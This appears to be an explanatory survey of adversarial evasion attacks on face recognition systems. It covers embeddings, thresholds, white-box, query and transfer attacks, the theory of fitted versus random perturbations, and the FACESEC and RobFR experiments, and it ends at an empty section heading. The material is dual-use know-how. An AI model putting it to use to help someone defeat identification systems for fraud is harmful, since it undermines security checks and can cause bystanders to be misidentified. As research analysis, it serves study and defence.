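# Evading face recognition: how far attacks depend on knowing the target system, and whether laboratory results hold for deployed systems

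## How face recognition works and what an attacker can know about it

A face recognition system compares images of faces to confirm that a person is who they claim to be or to identify an unknown person. Phones use these systems to unlock, border gates to check passports, and police to search for suspects. Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson made the first attempts in the 1960s. A person marked the corners of the eyes and other points on each photograph by hand, and a computer compared the distances between them. Neural networks now do nearly all face recognition.

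An evasion attack changes a face, or a photograph of one, so that the system fails to match it to the right person. People attempt this to protect their privacy or to commit fraud. Many claim that these attacks require knowledge of the target system or access to it. "Target system" here means the whole installation, including the camera, software, settings and stored photographs. An attacker may know about some of these parts but not others, so the claim is hard to judge without first describing each part.

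### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a street camera takes a picture, called the probe, of a woman whose passport photograph the operator already holds. According to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical account of how these systems turn faces into numbers, the probe starts as about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total).

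These steps make up the front end. Alignment can improve accuracy substantially. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

The square then goes to the recogniser, a neural network that turns it into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. No single number stands for the length of the nose or the colour of the eyes. The developers adjusted the network's weights (its internal numbers) on millions of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person gave similar lists and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones. The system compares the new embedding with those in its gallery, the store of reference photographs or their embeddings, and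 declares a match if the similarity passes a threshold. In some installations a person then looks at the result.

### Similarity and the threshold

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings x and y it is

S(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when both vectors point in the same direction.

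With embeddings of three numbers instead of 512, the passport photograph might give (2, 1, 2) and the street photograph (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and each list has length 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.889. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) calculated a threshold of 0.467 for FaceNet at a false accept rate of 1%. The woman's score is well above that, so she matches. If a change to the street photograph turns its last number from 1 into −1, the products add up to 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 and the length stays at 3. The score falls to 4/9, or 0.444, which is below the threshold, so the system declares no match.

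Two points from this example also apply to real systems. First, the attacker can change only the pixels or the face, not the embedding itself, and needs information about the recogniser to find the small pixel change that produces the right shift. Second, a score of 0.444 is still very high for two strangers, since only about one pair in a hundred scores above 0.467. The woman has escaped the match, but she is still one of the closest faces in the gallery to her own photograph.

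The operator sets the threshold by choosing a false accept rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system may wrongly declare a match. Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 portraits from a public collection and scored all 124,750 possible pairs, treating every pair as two different people. For a false accept rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of the pairs, roughly 1,250, exceed. On correctly aligned faces, this gave thresholds of 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467 for four public recognisers. A score of 0.3 is therefore a match on three of them but not on FaceNet, and the same two photographs would not get the same score from all four. The threshold also depends on how the photographs are prepared. For one of the four recognisers, it rises from 0.288 to 0.402 when the network receives whole photographs instead of aligned crops.

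A stricter operator sets a higher threshold to get a lower false accept rate. For unlocking a phone, NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that a good balance might be to let a random stranger in once in 10,000 tries and refuse the owner once in 100,000. A higher threshold protects against impersonation, in which the attacker tries to match someone else, but it makes evasion easier because the attacker's score doesn't have to fall as far.

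Published systems use very different match thresholds. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance prototype, declares a match above a similarity score of 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Both use ArcFace recognisers and cosine similarity, so an attacker who correctly guessed the type of recogniser would still know little about the threshold. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* adopted 0.72 after trials on 200 pairs of photographs, in which the system found 81% of the true matches. It missed about one in five without any attack, and an evasion success rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

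### One-to-one, one-to-many, and the person at the end

In verification, the system compares the probe with the stored photographs of one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In identification, it compares the probe with everyone in the gallery. At a false accept rate of 1% per comparison, each search of a gallery of 10,000 people would yield about 100 wrong matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore treats the false positive rate of a search as depending on both the size of the gallery and the threshold. Operators tend to set stricter thresholds for large galleries, which makes evasion easier. But the gallery may hold several photographs of the evader, who must avoid matching any of them.

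Some searches have no threshold. They return the most similar faces in order and leave the decision to a human reviewer. A set of slides by Grother, who works on face recognition testing at NIST, shows a search whose eight best candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on (this software does not use the cosine scale). An automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 would return only the first. Suppose that candidate is the right person, and an attack lowers the score from 3.142 to 2.9. The automatic system now returns nobody, but the reviewer still sees the right person in second place. To evade the reviewed search, the attacker must either score too low to appear on the list or be unrecognisable to the reviewer.

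Police searches in the United Kingdom can combine the two designs. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes searches with two settings, the number of top matches to return and a minimum similarity. An outsider may know that a force uses face recognition without knowing either setting.

When the right person drops out of the results of a reviewed search, someone else ranks first, so evasion can harm a bystander even if the attacker did not intend to impersonate anyone. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines how well people judge police lineups that contain such a top-ranked stranger, drawn from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images.

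Results for impersonation and evasion are poor evidence about each other, because an altered photograph's embedding can move close enough to another person's to match it without moving far enough from the original person's to avoid a match. Suppose two people's embeddings are at right angles, so that their similarity is 0. An altered photograph of one of them whose embedding lies exactly halfway between the two scores 0.707 against both, so at a threshold of 0.467 it matches both people. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which, without access to the target, a successful impersonation did not guarantee a successful evasion.

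### Changing the probe or changing the gallery

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) sorts the tools then available for avoiding face recognition by the stage each one interferes with. The five stages are collecting images, running the front end, training the recogniser, building the gallery, and matching a new photograph. Most evasion research concerns matching, but several well-known privacy tools work on the gallery.

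An attacker who alters the probe must avoid a match with accurate photographs already in the gallery. To do so on one occasion, they need to move the probe's embedding far enough from the stored ones, but the gallery remains unchanged for the next attempt. Knowing the recogniser would help them most, because it determines how a given change affects the score. Depending on the setting, they may be able to try again after a failure.

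A person can instead alter the gallery by changing their own photographs before posting them online. An operator collects the altered pictures, and a later, unaltered picture from a street camera then fails to match them. The person has to guess which photographs the operator will collect, which recogniser will process them, and how the system will look for a match. Fawkes, a tool from 2020, is designed for an operator who trains a small classifier on top of the embeddings. LowKey and FoggySight, both from 2021, are designed for systems that search for the nearest stored embeddings. Wenger and colleagues found that all the gallery tools of that time assumed some knowledge of the recogniser or of the matching rule. The person also has to choose the alterations before the target system processes any photographs, perhaps before the system exists, and one unaltered photograph posted by a friend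 can undo much of the protection.

Laboratory tests can hide this difference. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so the score is the same whichever photograph is the stored one. *AuraMask* (2026), a project on privacy filters for photographs, assumes a comparison between one altered photograph and one unaltered photograph. A test of this kind produces a single number that a reader could apply whether or not the altered photograph is the stored one. The test does not account for other, clean photographs of the same person that the gallery may contain.

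### Levels of access

An attacker is best placed with white-box access, which means full knowledge of the recogniser, including its weights. The attacker can then calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change lowers the match score. Query access is weaker and means the attacker can only submit images and observe the response. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) distinguishes two kinds of query attack. In score-based attacks the system returns a number, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even slightly. In decision-based attacks it returns only the verdict, so the attacker sees no effect from most changes until one crosses the threshold. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure is for classifiers in general. That many queries may be feasible against an online service, but not against a street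 camera, which doesn't show its results to passers-by.

With no access of either kind, the attacker can still attempt a transfer attack by designing the change on surrogate models, such as public recognisers, and hoping that it also works on the target. The attacker doesn't know how similar the surrogates are to the target. Wenger and colleagues note that many operators, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license a recogniser instead of training one. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, add that developers have a strong incentive to start from a free public model and retrain only its last layers. An attacker with no access to a target may therefore have a model closely related to its recogniser without knowing it.

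The literature uses "black-box" for more than one of these levels. NIST uses it for an attacker who can send queries to the target. Kilany and Mahfouz use it for one who builds the attack on different models and hopes it transfers. Wenger and colleagues use it for anyone without full access. When a paper reports black-box success, the reader therefore has to check whether the attacker could query the target. Wenger and colleagues found that 7 of 30 proposals in 2021 assumed white-box access, which they considered often unrealistic, and that only 12 of the 30 had been tested on at least one real-world system.

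Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who does not fit on this scale. They altered a recogniser's weights before deployment, and it then failed to match two ordinary photographs of a chosen celebrity 97% to 98% of the time. The celebrity does not have to change anything or know anything about the finished system, but someone has to get the altered network installed.

### What there is to know

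In most papers, even white-box access covers only the recogniser. There are at least seven things about a deployed system that an attacker may or may not know.

- The recogniser: its design, its vendor, its exact weights, or none of these.
- The training data. Two networks of identical design give different embeddings if they learned from different faces. Operators seldom disclose the mix of academic, proprietary and scraped images behind a product.
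- The front end, which resamples the picture and can change a perturbation before it reaches the recogniser. This is one of the easier things to guess, since Parlayıcı and colleagues regard two detectors and one five-point template as the de facto standard.
- The threshold. An attacker who does not know it cannot tell how far the score must fall, and has to aim lower than may be necessary.
- The gallery photographs: how many there are, how old, and in what pose. Zehavi and colleagues object that attacks often require knowledge of these images, which they call unrealistic. The objection seems weaker for evasion than for impersonation. An evader has plenty of pictures of their own face, and a good recogniser places all of them close to the stored one.
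- The camera, with its resolution, angle and lighting. This hardly matters for an uploaded photograph and matters a great deal for anything worn on the face.
- Human checks, before or after the software runs. Zehavi and colleagues point out that many physical disguises look strange, and that a border officer can ask a traveller to take their glasses off.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

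A person can evade face recognition without knowledge of the target system or access to it by covering their face or turning away from the camera. Wenger and colleagues mention a Chinese artist who in late 2020 used a map of street cameras to guide people past them with their heads turned away, which required knowledge of the cameras but not of the software. The strong claim that no evasion attack works without knowledge of the system or access to it is therefore false if taken literally, and is worth testing only for changes that leave the face in view and recognisable to other people.

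The strong form also needs a sensible definition of "no knowledge". Anyone who mounts a transfer attack assumes that the target is a neural network that compares embeddings after the usual preprocessing. That is general knowledge of the field, which could come from a textbook. If it does not count as knowledge of the target, one transfer attack that reliably makes the target miss more often than it ordinarily does is enough to refute the strong form.

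The weak form is that an attacker who knows less succeeds less often. Testing this requires comparing experiments that withhold one item of information at a time while keeping the faces, the size of the change and the false accept rate the same, so a single case cannot settle it. The answer may well differ from item to item. Not knowing the threshold might lower the success rate only slightly if the attacker can push the score far down, while not knowing the recogniser might lower it a great deal. Attacks could still be practical even if the weak form is true. If going without access cut the success rate from 95% to 60%, most attempts would still succeed.

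## Theory: why a small change must be fitted to the model

A mathematical argument supports the claim that an attacker must know the target system. A perturbation too faint for people to notice can change a match score greatly only if it shifts thousands of pixel values in the right directions at once, and those directions depend on the recogniser. Researchers developed most of this argument for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. It also applies to face recognition because it requires only a score that depends on the pixels and a threshold that the score can cross.

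### A score that is a weighted sum

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a very simple case, a score that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most e and wants the score to fall as far as possible. They lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each time by the full e. The score then falls by

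e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit has a larger effect, because each value can contribute at most e times the size of its weight. To build this change, the attacker needs to know the sign of every weight but not its size.

An attacker who knows nothing about the weights can raise or lower each pixel value at random, with equal probability. Some of these changes lower the score and others raise it, so they largely cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical size of the effect is e times the Euclidean length of the list of weights, √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

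With only three weights, say 3, −1 and 2, and e equal to 1, the best change moves the score by 6 and a random one by about 3.7, so knowing the weights makes little difference. The gap widens with the number of pixel values, n, because the sum of the weights' sizes grows in proportion to n, while their Euclidean length grows only in proportion to the square root of n. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, the sum of their sizes is about 30,000 standard deviations and their Euclidean length about 194. The best change then moves the score about 155 times as far as a random one.

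For the woman whose street photograph scored 0.889 against her passport photograph, the score has to fall by 0.422 to reach the threshold of 0.467. If a fitted change of one grey level per value, on a scale of 256 levels, is just enough to do this, a random change of the same size would typically move her score by 0.003, and would raise it as often as lower it. To move the score by 0.422, random changes would have to be about 155 grey levels per value, which is more than half the range from black to white and would destroy most of the photograph.

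The ratio of 155 depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If only one pixel value had a nonzero weight, fitted and random changes would be equally strong. If all the weights had the same size, the ratio would be 194. If only 1% of the values had nonzero weights, all of the same size, it would be about 19.

Close to any one photograph, a smooth function such as a recogniser behaves approximately like a weighted sum. The weights are the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. White-box access lets the attacker compute the whole gradient at once. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to fit perturbations to a network for reading handwritten digits, the network misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

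They then retrained the same kind of network on fitted perturbations with the correct labels, and the error fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random noise evidently contains so little of the harmful pattern that a network can learn to tolerate the noise and remain almost as vulnerable to fitted perturbations as before.

### Random and worst-case changes in general

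The result holds even if the score is not exactly linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to fitted changes for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to classifiers in general. It measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length instead of limiting each pixel separately. The decision boundary is the surface on which the classifier's answer changes. To carry an image across this boundary, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so, where d is the number of pixel values. For the face image, that is about 194 times as long. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi,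 2018) obtained related bounds for other kinds of noise, including noise with a limit on each pixel.

The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who is partly informed. This attacker picks m directions at random and finds the best perturbation that combines them, which has to be about

√(d/m) × r

long. The reason is that m random directions contain, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of the gradient, and hence √(m/d) of its length. An attacker who can search only 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation 10 times as long as the best one, whereas one might have guessed 100 times. With a quarter of the directions it is twice as long. The first scraps of information about a model are worth far more than the last.

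The proof requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat near the image. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure its curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, which looked flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. They also tested the formula on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each. With as few as 1% of the directions available, the average length needed was still within 10% of the prediction. None of the networks was a face recogniser, but such close agreement across networks of quite different sizes makes it likely that the formula applies more widely.

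### How queries replace the gradient

An attacker who can submit images and see the scores can measure the gradient instead of computing it. They change one pixel value slightly, submit the image, note how much the score moved, and repeat for each value. The number of queries therefore grows with the number of dimensions. The face image would need 37,633, one for each value and one for the unaltered image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, give the corresponding figure for a common object classifier as 268,204.

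An attacker can use fewer queries by nudging all the values at once in a random pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which concerns software that reads text from images, reports that each random pattern takes two queries, whatever the size of the image. But by the same reasoning as before, k random patterns recover only about √(k/d) of the gradient. For the face image, 376 patterns would give the attacker 10% of the best effect, and 50% would take about 9,400.

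An attack can still succeed with a poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues gave an attack the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. A single step using these signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were right. If the score were linear, the step would have one fifth of the greatest possible effect. A real attacker can also take a small step based on a rough estimate, then measure again from the new position.

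The same paper proves that the standard estimation method is already about as good as possible for an attacker with no prior information about the gradient. The researchers improved on it by using two regularities: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and the gradient changes little from one small step to the next. This cut the average number of queries in a successful attack under a per-pixel limit from 1,735 to 1,117, and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%. An attacker can learn such regularities from other models without access to the target, so general knowledge of image networks can replace some of the queries.

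The same geometry applies if the system returns only a yes or no, but the attacker has to estimate the slopes from coarser measurements, because each query gives at most one such answer.

### Transfer as partial knowledge

Without queries, the attacker has to take the signs from a surrogate model and accept that some will be wrong. On a linear score the cost is easy to calculate. If the surrogate gets a share p of the signs right, and its errors fall equally on large and small weights, the correct nudges contribute p of the best effect and the wrong ones take away 1 − p. The attack keeps

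p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of the effect it would have with full knowledge. A surrogate that gets 55% of the signs right keeps 10%, which is still about 15 times the typical effect of random signs. In the earlier example, the attacker would need changes of 10 grey levels instead of one, against 155 for someone guessing.

Getting 55% of the signs right is much better than getting 50% right, because luck will not produce it: among 37,632 coin tosses, the share of heads almost always lies between 49% and 51%. If every sign is as unpredictable as a coin toss, learning them all requires 37,632 yes-or-no answers, but the minimum for a pattern that is 55% right is only about 270, by a standard result in information theory. Practical query methods may not come close to that minimum, but it shows how little an attacker has to know about a target before a perturbation begins to work.

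The assumption about errors is probably somewhat pessimistic. A surrogate is more likely to have the wrong sign for a weight close to zero, where a slight difference between the models is enough to flip it, and such an error weakens the attack only a little. If the weights of the surrogate and target are correlated Gaussian numbers that agree in sign 55% of the time, the attack keeps nearly 16% of the best effect.

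Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the corresponding rule for a limit on Euclidean length. If gₛ is the surrogate's gradient and gₜ the target's, and both models are approximately linear near the image, then

share of the effect kept = (gₛ · gₜ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gₜ‖)

This is the cosine similarity that recognisers use to compare embeddings, applied here to gradients. A cosine of 0.1 means that the gradients are 84 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. But two random directions in 37,632 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.005, so 0.1 is about 19 times what chance would give.

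Transfer also depends on how steep the target's score is, because the same perturbation moves a steeper score further. The third factor in the analysis is how much retraining the surrogate on a different sample of data changes its surface. If the surface changes a lot, a perturbation may exploit a quirk of one surrogate that no other model shares.

To check these predictions, Demontis and colleagues attacked models that read handwritten digits and models that detect malicious Android apps. In the digit experiment, they trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and sent no queries to the target. Attacks lost less of their white-box effect when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well, and simpler surrogates tended to work better than complex ones. The paper tests faces only in attacks that corrupt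 the training data, so it supports the general mechanism but gives no transfer rate for evading a recogniser.

An attacker who knows this rule still cannot use it to predict whether a particular attack will work, because calculating the cosine requires the target's gradient, which the attacker does not have.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The gradients of two models often point in similar directions. The algebra does not guarantee this, but there are several explanations for it.

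*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many different directions of change to an image can fool a model. It proves that when a model's score is linear, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve a share α of the largest possible effect. At a share of 10%, there can be 100 such directions, so two models can differ considerably and still have some in common. For a pair of simple digit-reading networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters as many face recognisers do, the numbers were only 15 and 2.

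They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Along the fitted direction, an image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the boundary of an ordinary digit network, and other models' boundaries were about 0.32 units from that point. An attacker who moves the image a fifth farther than the first model requires will therefore often fool the other model too. This agrees with the linear argument, in which a larger perturbation makes up for a poorer fit.

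One of their attacks used no surrogate model. It shifted pictures of the digits 3 and 7 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. The accuracy of a neural network fell from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. Knowledge of the task was therefore enough to reduce accuracy without any knowledge of the model. Face recognition has no equally obvious line along which to shift an image, because a recogniser has to tell apart people who were not in its training data, while telling two digits apart is among the easiest tasks of this kind.

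Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share weaknesses because of their training data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict what a picture shows. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses these patterns misleads all of these networks.

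In their main experiment, they perturbed each training picture until a network misclassified it, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled the picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, every picture in the new collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered pictures in a ten-class test, where guessing gives 10%. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made on the original network, as the theory predicts. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes, and cite another researcher's perturbations, which fool one network but do not fool others and teach a new network nothing useful.

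Later work has added mechanisms without displacing this one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the faint patterns rest on the same structure as features that people can recognise. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. The paper also argues that similar training data leads to similar overlaps. The evidence for this mechanism comes from small synthetic models in which the researchers could control the overlap.

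Other recent results suggest that two models may not share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with ones hardened by training on fitted perturbations. The hardened classifiers were sensitive in similar parts of the image, and attacks transferred easily between them. Ordinary classifiers showed almost no such similarity, and attacks transferred poorly between them, at least with a basic attack not designed to transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that perturbations made on ordinary surrogates are more specific to one model, unless the surrogate and target process images in very similar ways. That exception could matter for face recognition, because many operators buy a recogniser or adapt a public one.

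Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that transfer can fail altogether. They added an artificial mark to pictures of 3s and 7s that a quadratic model could use and a linear model could not. Before the change, attacks made for one model had also fooled the other more than 60% of the time. Afterwards both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. So accurate models for the same task need not share a weakness, and whether two face recognisers do has to be measured.

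Two networks can produce entirely different embeddings for the same face and still give the same result for every comparison. This happens when one network's embeddings are a rotated copy of the other's, because rotation leaves the cosines between photographs unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that in this case a perturbation of the input works equally well on both models, whereas one applied directly to the internal numbers usually does not transfer. An evader changes the input, so the 512 numbers in the surrogate's embedding can differ from the target's as long as the surrogate responds to changes in a face as the target does.

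### Where the argument stops

Real networks are less linear than the derivation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks made up of many linear pieces and traced which pieces a straight line through an image crosses. The original and perturbed images lay on different pieces, and a line in the fitted direction crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. At the least, it means the 155 and the 10% should not be read as predictions for a particular recogniser. The gap between random and fitted changes is better supported, because Fawzi and colleagues measured it on actual networks.

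Curvature also helps an evader, which the linear argument leaves out. Random noise raises a linear score as often as it lowers it. But two good photographs of the same person already have a high cosine, which cannot exceed 1, and most disturbances to one of the embeddings lower that cosine. Suppose noise shifts an embedding by a tenth of its length, at right angles to both the original embedding and the stored one. A score of 0.889 then falls to about 0.885. The drop is tiny, but a shift of this kind always causes one, and a larger shift causes a larger drop. Curvature doesn't help an impersonator in this way, because they have to move towards one particular face.

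Independent coin tosses are also about the weakest uninformed attack. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the effects of a smooth random pattern should cancel out less than those of pixel-by-pixel noise. The ratio of 155 compares full knowledge with no knowledge of any kind, and hardly any real attacker knows so little.

The argument applies only while e is small. A scarf, heavy makeup or a strong blur can remove the information that every recogniser depends on, so the attacker doesn't need the model's gradient.

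Within these limits, theory supports the weak form of the claim. For a given small change, an attacker with a worse estimate of the target's gradient should expect a smaller effect. The strong form holds only if "knowledge of the system" includes everything that correlates with its gradient, such as a public recogniser trained on similar faces. The strong form fails if the phrase has its ordinary meaning, because a perturbation must fit the target to some degree, but an attacker may find that fit without ever examining or querying the target.

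Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threshold, the starting score and the size of change the attacker can get away with, as well as the share of the effect the attacker keeps. The first three cannot be derived from the geometry. An attacker who keeps 10% of the effect still succeeds if the best perturbation within the limit could lower the score by ten times the amount required, but always fails if that perturbation is only just sufficient.

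## Controlled experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge

Theory predicts that a change of a given size has less effect when the attacker knows less about the recogniser, but it doesn't predict how often such an attack still works. To measure this, researchers take recognisers whose weights are public and hide the target's design, its training data, or everything except its outputs from the attacker. They then count how many attacks succeed.

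### Hiding the design or the training data

The most direct experiment of this kind is *FACESEC* (2021), in which Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked five recognisers: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They turned each into a closed-set system, which picks a name from a fixed list of people (here 100) instead of comparing a similarity score with a threshold. They attacked one photograph of each person, so one percentage point in a system's results equals one photograph.

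The attacker had one of four levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could reproduce the target and fit the change to it. An attacker who knew only the design trained a surrogate of the same design on different photographs. An attacker who knew only the training data used it to train the other four designs, then looked for a change that fooled all four at once. An attacker who knew neither also used the other four designs, but trained them on the different photographs. None of these attackers sent queries to the target.

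Tong and colleagues tried four kinds of digital change to face images. One was a faint change to the whole image, altering each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. The other three were strong patterns confined to a glasses frame, to stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or to a face mask. Nobody wore the glasses, stickers or masks in front of a camera. The table gives the average evasion success rate over the five systems.

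| Change | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, whole image | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Glasses frame | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the system's design helped attackers much more than knowing its training data, which barely helped. The difference was largest for stickers on FaceNet, which succeeded 1% of the time for an attacker who knew the training data and 92% of the time for one who knew the design. Attackers who knew less succeeded less often with all four kinds of change. However, faint changes did not require either kind of knowledge, since they still worked about three times in four for an attacker who had neither.

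The columns differ in the number of surrogates as well as in the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who didn't know the target's design used four surrogates with other designs, while one who knew it used a single surrogate with the same design. Against the middle-sized ArcFace, faint changes succeeded 87% of the time with no knowledge and 81% with the design known. The difference in surrogates probably makes knowing the design look less valuable than it is.

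The use of pretrained recognisers probably has the opposite effect. Tong and colleagues built the closed-set systems by taking recognisers already trained on large face collections and training them further on 15,000 photographs of the 100 people. If they built the surrogates in the same way, an attacker who "knew the design" also had the target's starting weights, while one who "knew the training data" knew only the 15,000 photographs added at the end. Shared starting weights might then explain much of the difference between the two columns.

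An appendix to *FACESEC* avoids this problem by testing open-set systems, which compare embeddings with a threshold, as most deployed systems do. The false accept rate was 0.1%. Faint changes fitted to one version of FaceNet fooled another version, trained on a different face collection, 94% of the time. Among the three ArcFace recognisers, which share their training data but differ in size, such changes worked only about 50% of the time. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data of FaceNet succeeded 55% of the time. Knowing the design therefore still seems to matter more than knowing the training data, although the 94% comes from a single pair of networks.

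Success also depended on the type of system. When the attacker had no knowledge of FaceNet, the glasses frame succeeded 13% of the time against the closed-set version and 54% against the open-set version. Faint changes succeeded more often against the closed-set version (83%) than the open-set one (55%). To evade a closed-set system, a person has to be mistaken for somebody else on the list, whereas evading an open-set system only takes a low enough score. A success rate against one type of system therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other, even when the attacker's knowledge is the same.

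### More surrogates instead of more knowledge

The same appendix shows how much the extra surrogates helped. When an attacker who knew only the training data made faint changes, the best single surrogate gave an average success rate of 32%, and fitting the change to all four surrogates raised it to 72%. On VGGFace the rate rose from 8% to 43%. The true advantage is probably larger, because the single-surrogate figures use whichever surrogate worked best against each target, and a real attacker could not have known which one that was.

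A change that fools four different networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. The success rate more than doubled even though the attacker learned nothing more about the target, a larger gain than any in the table from knowing the training data. So an attacker can make up for some missing knowledge with more work. Using four networks did not help with stickers, which still failed at least 94% of the time against every target. Tong and colleagues left it to future research to make such patterns transfer.

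### White-box and transfer attacks on 15 recognisers

*FACESEC* covers only five networks, three of them closely related. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 15 public recognisers, including small ones designed for phones. With white-box access, they searched for the smallest change that made each recogniser reject a true match. When they used a standard attack that refines the change in small steps, the median limit on the change to any pixel value ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 grey levels across the recognisers. The single grey level assumed earlier for the woman's street photograph was therefore only slightly too low.

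The transfer tests allowed changes of 8 grey levels, 4.5 to 7.5 times what a white-box attack needs on a typical photograph. By the linear reasoning of the previous section, an attack on such a photograph then succeeds if it keeps between 13% and 22% of its full effect. This rough estimate suggests that faint changes transferred so well in *FACESEC*, which used the same limit, because the attacker had a lot of room for error. A report that an attack "transfers" means little unless it also gives the size of the change and the size that a white-box attacker would have needed.

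Each of the 15 recognisers served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other 14. Attacks transferred well between networks from the same design family and between networks trained with similar loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise). Attacks fitted to FaceNet, which differs from most of the others in both design and loss function, transferred worst. Attacks made on other models easily fooled the small networks. Yang and colleagues also found that recognisers rely on different parts of the same face, and that attacks transferred better when the surrogate could not depend too heavily on any one part.

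Some targets are much harder to attack than others, whatever the attacker knows. When Yang and colleagues trained recognisers on attacked images, the median change needed for white-box evasion rose to about 10 grey levels, more than the transfer tests allowed. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to between 85% and 91%, compared with at least 98% for the ordinary recognisers. Few operators are likely to accept that loss of accuracy, but an outsider cannot be sure whether a particular operator has.

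These results are dated, because the recognisers in both experiments are from the 2010s. Newer ones use larger training sets and sometimes a different kind of network.

### The same attack on different faces

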